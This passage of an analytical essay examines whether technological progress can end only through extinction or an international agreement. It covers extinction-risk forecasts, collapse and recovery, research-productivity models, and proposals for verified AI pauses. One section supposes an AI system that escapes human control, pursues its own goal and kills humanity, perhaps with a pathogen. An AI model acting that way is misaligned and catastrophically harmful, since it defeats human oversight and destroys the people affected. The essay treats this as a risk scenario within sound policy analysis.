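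The table shows what these figures imply if the risk never changes. The tournament's forecasts cover about 78 years, so the table scales them up to a century. It counts all of Ord's one in six as extinction, which overstates the risk of extinction.

| Estimate | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 2 centuries | Chance of surviving 10 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, at 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.01% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
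| Median superforecaster | 1.3% | 97% | 88% |
| Median expert | 7.6% | 85% | 45% |
| Ord | 16.7% | 69% | 16% |

If the risk stayed at Ord's figure of one in six per century, the chance of getting through two more centuries would be (5/6)², or 69%, and the chance of getting through ten would be (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. Anyone who calls a technology effectively certain to arrive must therefore be thinking of a fairly short period, believe the risk is much lower than Ord thinks, or expect it to fall.

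The risk might well fall. Bostrom suggests that the next few centuries could be unusually dangerous, because a civilization that survived them would have passed the most dangerous technological revolutions and might have self-sustaining colonies in space and superintelligent help with its planning. If the risk began at one in six per century and halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 70%, but if it stayed at one in six, the chance would be zero. Over very long periods, the trend in the risk therefore matters more than its present level, and the trend is even harder to estimate.

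The estimates rest on very little evidence. Ord says his numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to regard them as partly guesswork, since they combine judgements about events that are extremely rare or unprecedented. They note that a 2008 survey of risk experts gave a similar total, 19% by 2100. This is weak confirmation, because those experts had no better data.

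The tournament had its own problems. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously. Half the experts dropped out. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organizers paid for persuasive arguments. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expects a smaller effect among the experts and superforecasters, but even a thousandfold difference would change a 1% forecast to 0.001%.

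Later results do little to settle whether 1% or 6% is more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI, although AI could progress faster than they expected without being more dangerous than they thought.

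AI researchers also disagree about the risk of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

### Extinction with a technological successor

Human extinction would not necessarily end development. In the scenario behind much of the concern about AI, people lose control of a system that can plan much better than they can, and it pursues some goal without regard for human survival. Better chips, factories and energy sources would be useful for almost any large goal, so the system would have reason to continue developing technology, perhaps much faster than people did.

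If an AI system killed everyone, technological development would continue only if the system could run mines, power stations and chip factories without human workers. Killing everyone might take only a pathogen that the system had helped somebody design, so a system could end humanity, and development with it, before it was able to sustain itself. A capable successor might also stop once it had all the technology its goal required, and if it had no rivals, nothing would force it to go further.

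Bostrom conjectures that the important capabilities "will be obtained" but does not specify by whom. Displacement by AI obviously counts as an ending if the question is whether humanity will have these capabilities, but it may not if the question is only whether they will ever exist.

If AI systems carried on developing technology in every case covered by Ord's 1 in 10 risk from AI, and the risks are independent, the remaining risk would be 1 − (5/6)/(9/10), or about 7% per century. The chance that development survives ten centuries would then be 46% instead of 16%. Some AI catastrophes would leave no capable successor, so on Ord's figures the chance is somewhere between 16% and 46%. Step 2 of the argument is still wrong because it treats every extinction as the end of development.

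### Rebuilding after a collapse

A catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is more likely than one that kills everybody. The median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance that at least a tenth of the world's people would die within some five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. Most catastrophes of that size would probably not end industrial civilization everywhere. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans in the fourteenth century but had little lasting effect on Europe's technological development.

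Even a global collapse would probably leave enough people to start again. In Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considers a catastrophe that kills 90% of the population, wrecks infrastructure and severely disrupts the climate, as a nuclear winter might. That would leave 800 million people, and she thinks it very unlikely that all of them would die as a direct result. Survivors could live on leftover supplies for between a year and a decade, and use the time to learn how to farm, hunt and gather. If 99% died, there would still be 80 million people, roughly the world population in 2500 BC, as the video channel A Happier World points out in *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*

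Whether their descendants would rebuild an industrial civilization is a harder question. Rodriguez addressed it in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. She considers a pessimistic case in which the survivors lose both industry and farming, so they have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

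Farming looks like an easier step than industrialization. People in several parts of the world invented it independently within a few thousand years of each other, after the last ice age gave way to a stable, temperate climate. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and historians disagree about how lucky that was. Some think Rome or Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery in the eleventh century, could have industrialized. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. The lack of a second case is only weak evidence of luck, because British methods spread so quickly that no other country had time to industrialize independently.

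Rodriguez guesses that a farming society would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialize, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimates how much faster or slower the process would be the second time:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources, but also leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
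| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years in her better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her worse one. She compares these times with a natural extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, which gives humanity a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering before it goes extinct from natural causes.

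Most of the speed-up comes from institutions, a factor that Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the range is about 0.5 to 9 times, so recovery could take twice as long as the first industrialization. The high chance of recovery depends much less on the speed-up than on the extinction rate, because even 100,000 years is short compared with 870,000. With the looser bound of 1 in 14,000, her worse case gives a 32% to 93% chance of recovery. The lower rate seems more reasonable, because small groups of farmers and foragers would face much the same natural hazards as the ancestors whose survival the bound is based on.

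Optimism that knowledge would survive a collapse rests largely on libraries. There are about 2.6 million, and Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. However, having an example to copy has not always been enough to recover a lost skill. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon's concrete dome stood in Rome the whole time. Skills that people learn by practice are especially vulnerable in a small population. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and progress depends on the few who end up better. If there are too few pupils, none may surpass the teacher, and the skill decays from one generation to the next.

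Fuel is a more serious worry, because earlier generations have already burned the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez replies that North Antelope Rochelle, a single surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Plenty of coal therefore remains near the surface, but people without diesel excavators might not be able to dig it up at that rate, and they might not live near it. They could also use charcoal and water power. A Happier World, which bases its video on William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, is more worried and says preserving accessible coal is another reason to close coal plants.

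Rodriguez became more pessimistic after writing the draft, mainly because of climate change. If farming first appeared only once the climate had become stable and temperate, extreme warming could make it much harder to start again, which would undermine her most confident claim, that survivors would soon be farming. She notes that temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and that humanity could stagnate for millennia.

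Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on the subject, summarizes his conclusion in a comment on A Happier World's video. He thinks that a permanent collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out, and that the more important question is what ethical and political systems the recovered world would have. That seems about right on the evidence. If every catastrophe in the experts' 20% became a complete global collapse, and survivors failed to recover 3% of the time, permanent collapse would add only 0.6 percentage points to the risk this century. The 3% could be much too low in the extreme-warming scenario.

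Repeated collapse would mostly delay development. If each new civilization had a one in four chance of getting through the dangerous period and each cycle took 4,000 years, it would take an average of four cycles, or 16,000 years. But each cycle would also use up fuel and ores, and Rodriguez is much less sure that humanity could rebuild many times than that it could rebuild once. Suppose the first attempt has a 50% chance of success and the chance halves with every attempt after that. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then about 71%. In the other 29% of cases, civilizations keep rising and falling until there are too few resources left to build another. Repeated collapse can therefore end development only if each collapse makes the next recovery harder. Renewable fuel and scrap metal limit how much harder it gets.

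### A shrinking supply of researchers

Development could also fade out without a catastrophe. The economic case for this begins with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020), which measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some measure of technology by the effective number of people working to improve it. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

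Steady percentage growth has required more and more researchers, but an economist could reasonably object to the paper's title on the grounds that the measure makes decline almost unavoidable. If each researcher added the same absolute amount to output every year, percentage growth would fall as output rose, even though ideas would be no harder to find in the ordinary sense.

Development slows but does not stop as ideas get harder to find. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers divided by *A^β*, where *A* is the level of technology and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply a *β* of about 3. If the number of researchers stays constant and *A* initially grows 1% a year, *A* takes about 230 years to double and about 1,900 more to double again. Progress becomes extremely slow, but technology eventually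 passes any given level.

A shrinking research workforce, by contrast, would limit how far technology can advance even if ideas did not get harder to find, as Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his simplest model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. If that number falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at today's rate (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100). If today's researchers raise technology 1% a year, technology will approach a limit of e^(0.01 × 100), or about 2.7, times its present level. In general, the limit is e^(*g*/*η*) times today's level, where *g* is the present growth rate and *η* is the rate at which the workforce shrinks.

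If ideas also get harder to find, the limit falls to (1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*). For *β* = 3 and the same 1% rates, that is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. "Technology" in these models means productivity, so the result can't be used to identify which capabilities would be missing. But a world that never became even three times as productive as ours would probably lack many of the capabilities that continued development would bring.

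A decline of 1% a year is not an extreme assumption. If women had 1.5 children each on average, as in many rich countries, each generation would be a little under three quarters the size of the one before, a decline of about 1% a year. World population is still growing, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that research increasingly suggests it will peak this century.

The number of researchers need not fall as soon as the population does. About one person in a thousand is a researcher, and raising that share 50-fold, to 5%, could offset a 1% annual population decline for about 390 years. In the simple model, this raises the limit from 2.7 to about 136 times today's level, but with *β* = 3, the limit rises only from 1.6 to 2.5 times. How much it would help to put more people into research therefore depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

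The population also can't shrink forever without dying out. A population of 8 billion that shrank by 1% a year would fall below a million in about 900 years. If birth rates recovered before then, the workforce could grow again and the limit would disappear. They might well recover, since families that want many children make up a larger share of each generation, although some of today's high-fertility groups, such as the Amish, might not supply many researchers. Even if the population only stabilized, Jones's equations would give slow progress with no upper limit. A permanent stop would require something the equations omit, such as a population so small that skills decay as fast as people can improve them.

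### AI researchers

If AI systems could do everything that human researchers do, the size of the research workforce would depend on chips and electricity, and a falling population would no longer limit it. With *β* = 3, that workforce would have to grow about 3% a year to raise technology by 1% a year indefinitely. This is a modest rate for computing power, at least until energy or materials run short.

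Partial automation has a much smaller effect. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in every project instantly and at no cost, but people still have to do the other 10%. Each person could then complete ten times as many projects, so the 100 years' worth of remaining research would become 1,000. In the simple model, this raises the limit from 2.7 to about 22,000 times today's level, which is practically no limit. But with *β* = 3, the limit rises only from 1.6 to about 3.1 times today's level, so even a small share of work that only people can do could permanently limit technology.

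The share of the work that needs people has been changing quickly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test selects the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also sped up part of the software that Google uses to train its Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. People chose the problems and wrote the tests. AI systems have gone much further since, most clearly in mathematics, where by late 2026 they were proving results that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

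Mathematics and programming are favourable cases, because a computer can check many of the answers in seconds. Finding out whether a drug is safe over ten years still takes ten years, and people or robots have to prepare the samples and repair the equipment. Full automation would therefore need capable robots as well as capable software. Waiting for a trial to finish delays research but doesn't create a shortage of people, so it doesn't produce the limit in Jones's model. Only tasks that machines could never take over would produce that limit. It is hard to name one within research itself, though deciding what research is for may be one.

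Timing also makes this kind of stagnation less likely. A falling population would restrict research over centuries, while AI systems are taking over parts of it now. A shortage of people would hold research back only if automation stalled for a very long time or people prevented it. If the population kept shrinking, a permanent ban on AI research could therefore eventually stop development in other fields too, even though nobody had agreed to stop it.

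### Whether "extinction or coordination" is enough

Bostrom's survey of futures includes permanent collapse and stagnation, which "extinction or coordination" leaves out. How much this omission matters depends on the period considered.

The claim that technology will keep advancing unless humanity dies out or agrees to stop leaves out collapse and stagnation. Over the next century or two, these risks look fairly small compared with the estimates for extinction, and stagnation looks less likely the more research AI can do. The claim is therefore a reasonable approximation for the period that most political arguments are about, provided that "dies out" means leaving no technological successor. Over tens of thousands of years, which is the period that matters for Bostrom's conjecture, the claim is much less secure because nobody has a good basis for dismissing collapse or stagnation.

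## What an agreement to halt a technology would require

An agreement is the only way people would choose to end technological development. Extinction, collapse and stagnation would end it whether or not people wanted that. An agreement can halt a technology, permanently or for a stated time, only if the actors who could build it prefer holding back together to racing, and each is confident enough that the others are holding back.

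### When joint restraint is stable

Suppose two countries can each race to build a powerful technology or hold back. The payoffs below are invented, but they follow the usual account of arms races. Each country would most like to be the only one with the technology, and would rather both held back than both raced.

| A country's payoff | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 6 | 0 |
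| It races | 10 | 5 |

If nothing else is at stake, each country does better by racing, whether its rival halts (10 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 0). So both race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both halted, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that if either country races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by 20. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 20*p*, which is less than 6 once *p* exceeds 0.2. Above that level, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because it faces the same risk either way and gets 5 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and each country needs assurance that the other will hold back. At *p* = 0.3, holding back is the better choice only if a country thinks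 the chance that its rival will race is below about 29%. At *p* = 0.5, the threshold is about 55%.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual field) may have this structure. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country should rush if the other is rushing, but rushing alone raises the risk by 40 percentage points, which might well outweigh the benefit of winning. He warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a game, since a government that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to cheat first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly concludes that cooperation is the better strategy for the United States, because the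 assumptions that would justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

The 0.2 threshold is the extra gain from racing alone (4) divided by the loss from a catastrophe (20), so a loss of 200 would lower it to 0.02. In practice, each government acts on its own estimate of *p*. A government that puts it at 0.1 is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will race if it can do so without penalty, but it would sign an enforceable agreement because mutual racing is worth only 3 to it. A government that expects to win the race might not sign at all, and Carlsmith points out that one actor who thinks the danger is imaginary could make the whole arrangement fail.

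Verification can keep parties in an agreement even if there is no danger. Suppose *p* is zero again and inspectors catch a cheater with probability *q*, in which case the cheater gains nothing. Cheating is then worth 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 6 once *q* exceeds 0.4, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter them. If the other parties also impose a penalty of 10 on a cheater they catch, *q* needs to exceed only 0.2. This supports Wagman's approach in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), which is to accept that perfect verification is impossible and aim to make cheating detectable enough, and harmful enough to the cheater, that both countries prefer to comply.

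The condition that a caught cheater gains nothing is hard to meet, because the others must catch it early enough to stop it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for a pause in AI development. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the others have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Gan also finds that the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the game above, each country gains only 1 from joint restraint when *p* is zero, so even fairly cheap inspections could outweigh the benefit of the deal. At *p* = 0.1, the gain is 3.

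### Members, limits and inspections

The details depend on the technology, and the most developed recent proposals are about AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. So they want the two countries to lead a coalition, bring in nearly every other country with offers of security and access to AI, and deny chips to those that refuse.

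The members then need something to count. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, explains why most proposals choose computing power. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, their owners can keep others from using them, and inspectors can measure what they do, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the limit. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

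To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the large sites, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring in the chips. Verification looks feasible for data centres that use as much power as a town, but it is much harder for small devices. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the task into keeping known chips under control, keeping violators from acquiring more, and finding hidden ones. As the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first.

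Inspectors can only report a violation, so the members also have to decide how to respond. Scher and colleagues start with diplomacy and sanctions, and allow countries to escalate to other ways of disrupting the prohibited project. Carlsmith says more explicitly that the last resort may be a cyberattack or a military strike on a data centre. He suggests that members could deliberately build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each side can threaten the other's investment. The threat might well deter cheating, but carrying it out could start a war between nuclear powers.

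Someone also has to decide when development may resume. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Wagman would have governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which work stops when they appear. Carlsmith points out that inspections don't solve the problem of showing a rival country that a new model is safe. Within one country, a company can show a regulator confidential evidence of safety. Rival countries have no regulator whose staff both would trust with their best algorithms, and any secret that leaks could help a hidden project. A treaty that only halts development doesn't face this problem until someone wants to resume.

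### How better algorithms erode the limit

A cap on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capability from fewer operations. If the computation needed for a dangerous system falls by a factor of *k* every year, a cap set at 1/*M* of the current requirement remains effective for ln *M* / ln *k* years. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold improvement per year, at which a cap with a hundredfold margin would last about 4.2 years.

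The latest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is slightly slower. It pools four measurements and gets about 2.5× a year, so the hundredfold margin would last five years. But his primary measurement is the cost of *running* a model at a given level of performance, whereas most proposed caps apply to training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho makes a rough guess that the computation needed for training falls about tenfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests an even higher figure.

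| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | How long a hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | 5 years (2.3 to 11) |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20× (2× to 200×) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |

The two higher figures probably overstate how fast a cap would erode during a halt. MIRI's figure measures how little computation developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. They can do this partly by training a small model on a large one's output, but under a successful halt nobody would have a dangerous model to copy. Many efficiency gains also appear only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold for very small training runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Developers who can't scale up may therefore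 miss much of the benefit. On the other hand, AI systems that do AI research could speed up the improvement, and progress can come in sudden jumps that don't show up in an average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

Governments could lower the cap every year to keep pace, but they would soon be regulating ordinary computers. A limit that started at 16 chips and shrank by a factor of 2.5 each year would fall to a single chip within about three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

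They conclude that a long halt has to restrict research as well, which they dislike but consider unavoidable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for training runs that use unfamiliar methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which gives inspectors something physical to look for. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research, after which tracking human experts will reveal much less about who is doing the work. Carlsmith estimates that an agreement limiting only computing power could hold for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer. That seems about right, though on the faster estimates a hundredfold margin would not be enough.

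### A halt, a delay or a limit on data centres

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a ban on superintelligence because they expect any version made with current methods to kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they argue that the ban could be narrow, so people could keep today's chatbots and work on self-driving cars and specialized medical AI could continue. Better verification would let governments safely allow more kinds of AI. Their evidence that governments can hold technology back includes American rules on drugs, housing, nuclear power and the licensing of hairdressers. These rules show that a government can slow its own industries, but agreeing with a rival to do so is harder.

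Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would impose such a halt, possibly for decades. They admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it, so they propose starting with transparency measures and adding the restrictions in stages. They also want governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because after that, controlling training would no longer be enough and inspectors would have to control the use of AI too.

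The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published a plan in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence instead. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look*, the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't stave it off. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, gives three reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

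- Agreements between rivals eventually break down.
- The two countries could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, but a government that hid the other 1.5% might be able to build superintelligence with them after somewhat more than a decade.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system may one day need only the kind of computer a university can afford.

The two governments would therefore raise the permitted level of capability together, and pause in the mid-2030s once AI matches the best human experts. They would keep these systems in closely guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, discusses it in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), whose summary gives a 5–20% chance that something like it happens. He sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The plan allows the pause to continue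 indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment, but all of Alexander's reasons for thinking it would fail would still apply.

Critics doubt that the plan's inspections would be ready or its pause stable. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by the project's own assessment many of the necessary verification systems do not exist yet, although the scenario has them working worldwide in about three years. He also thinks it treats Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips, as a side issue. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan details how to make computing power visible but lacks procedures for making decisions.

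Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes probably the most serious criticism. Computing power and knowledge of banned techniques would both accumulate during the pause, so a project that broke the rules might reach superintelligence within a week. Each side would then have a reason to cheat first. The plan calls for destroying the new data centres if the deal collapses. This would remove much of the accumulated computing power, but knowledge of the techniques would remain, and a week may be too short to notice the breach and act.

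The plan and the MIRI treaty also take nearly opposite approaches to research. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can check whether they are safe and no company gets far ahead. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the research. Openness makes it easier to trust a decision to proceed, but gives every hidden project the latest methods. If the halt has to last for decades, the case for restricting research is stronger. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors calls a full halt a serious proposal that might be better than the main plan.

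The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much simpler agreement, in which the US and China would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. The model is nuclear inspection, in which states declare their sites, account for their materials and admit inspectors at short notice. Gigawatt data centres are visible from space and give off obvious heat, so they would be easier to find than a uranium enrichment plant.

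A limit of this kind would be relatively easy to check, but it would not restrict existing data centres or better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, that is equivalent to a 12.5-fold increase in computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, a year's progress at the old pace would take about 2.7 years, or 1.7 years at Epoch AI's rate. The real delay would be shorter, because a cap on electrical power doesn't stop companies from installing chips that do more with each watt.

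### What waiting costs

Even if an agreement works perfectly, people still face other dangers during the delay. Carlsmith compares how much a year's delay reduces the risk from AI with what else might go wrong in that year. He puts the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, and notes that about 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Cutting that risk from 10% to 9.5%, for example, is a good trade for the survival of humanity, but a slightly bad one for people alive today if they care only about their own chances.

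Bostrom favored a shorter delay in 2026, according to Carlsmith, because he considered only people who are already alive. On that view, a delay of more than a few years is usually too long, even if the initial risk is very high, because the right length depends on how quickly waiting reduces the risk. Carlsmith thinks future generations should count for a lot, and expects a delay of several years, possibly many more, to be worth it. But he criticizes advocates who would demand something like a proof of safety before lifting a halt. The early years of alignment research are likely to reduce the risk most, so at some point another year of waiting will do more harm than good.

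He worries more about how a halt would work. It could erase democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or concentrate control over AI in one project or one dominant country. He still favours preparing ways to slow AI down, and thinks even a temporary success could make a large difference. He believes that deciding *never* to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and doubts that a permanent ban is possible because enforcement will be too imperfect.

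### Making a halt permanent

A permanent halt has to survive every change of government, every war and every advance in technology, while a temporary one only has to last until people have finished the work it was meant to allow. With a steady 2% chance of collapsing each year, an agreement would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and almost no chance of lasting 500. For it to last indefinitely, the yearly chance of collapse would have to keep falling towards zero, as with the risk of extinction. This probably means the enforcers would have to become steadily harder to evade or overthrow.

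Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that humanity might need enforcement of this kind. Ladish, in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, quotes his comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a destructive technology. Bostrom does not claim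 to know the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

If people could make nuclear bombs from household ingredients, a possibility Sandberg raised, deterrence would not be enough, because among billions of people a few would use one anyway. Governments would have to stop them beforehand, everywhere and for as long as the knowledge existed. Bostrom imagines an extreme form of such prevention, in which everybody wears a device that constantly transmits video and sound to monitoring stations. Ladish adds that even perfect coordination might fail, because researchers may not recognize a technology this dangerous until they have invented it.

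Any authority able to enforce a halt could also become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously even for AI, and thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that nobody is secretly doing research on algorithms would be much more frightening than inspecting chips. He also points out that national regulators can approve a technology without controlling it, but no neutral body exists to do the same between great powers.

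Defenders of an AI halt reply that racing is the greater threat to freedom. Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* likens critics who called chip tracking a "global panopticon" to technologists who insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce a regulation Washington would consider obvious. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and including sunset clauses, which end an authority's powers on a set date unless they are renewed.

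These replies are fairly convincing for a halt that lasts a few years and covers large data centres, since inspectors would have little reason to look at anyone's home computer. They are much weaker for a permanent halt, because inspectors would need access to more and more of ordinary life as the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell. A sunset clause would also be no safeguard, since the authority's powers could never be allowed to lapse.

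## What past attempts to restrain technologies show

People have tried to hold back particular technologies for centuries, so there is some evidence about how often it works. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has made the largest collection of cases and described it in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He looked for technologies that people delayed, decided against or abandoned, whether by their own choice, by agreement with others or because they had no choice. In online comments under the name MMMaas, he mentions about 160 candidate cases, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to advanced AI. He calls the list preliminary and says many entries need much more investigation, so the total doesn't show how many attempts at restraint succeeded.

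Many of the delays on the list had nothing to do with danger. People wove for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting held back some technologies, and others lost out to rival approaches that already had funding. The deliberate refusals are more relevant. The United States turned down nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences, partly because of their risks and its treaty commitments. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

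Critics suspect that some of these technologies were simply too expensive or not good enough. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, in a comment on the essay, finds this deeply implausible and points to the weakness of early batteries, since battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The same objection applies to Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit. The needles were launched in 1963, but the project ended largely because communications satellites did the job better. Maas accepts that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too costly, and that the reasons for ending a project are often hard to separate.

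AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test. Its main category covers technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue and resisted because of ethical concerns or harm to other people. The group has investigated three:

- Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.
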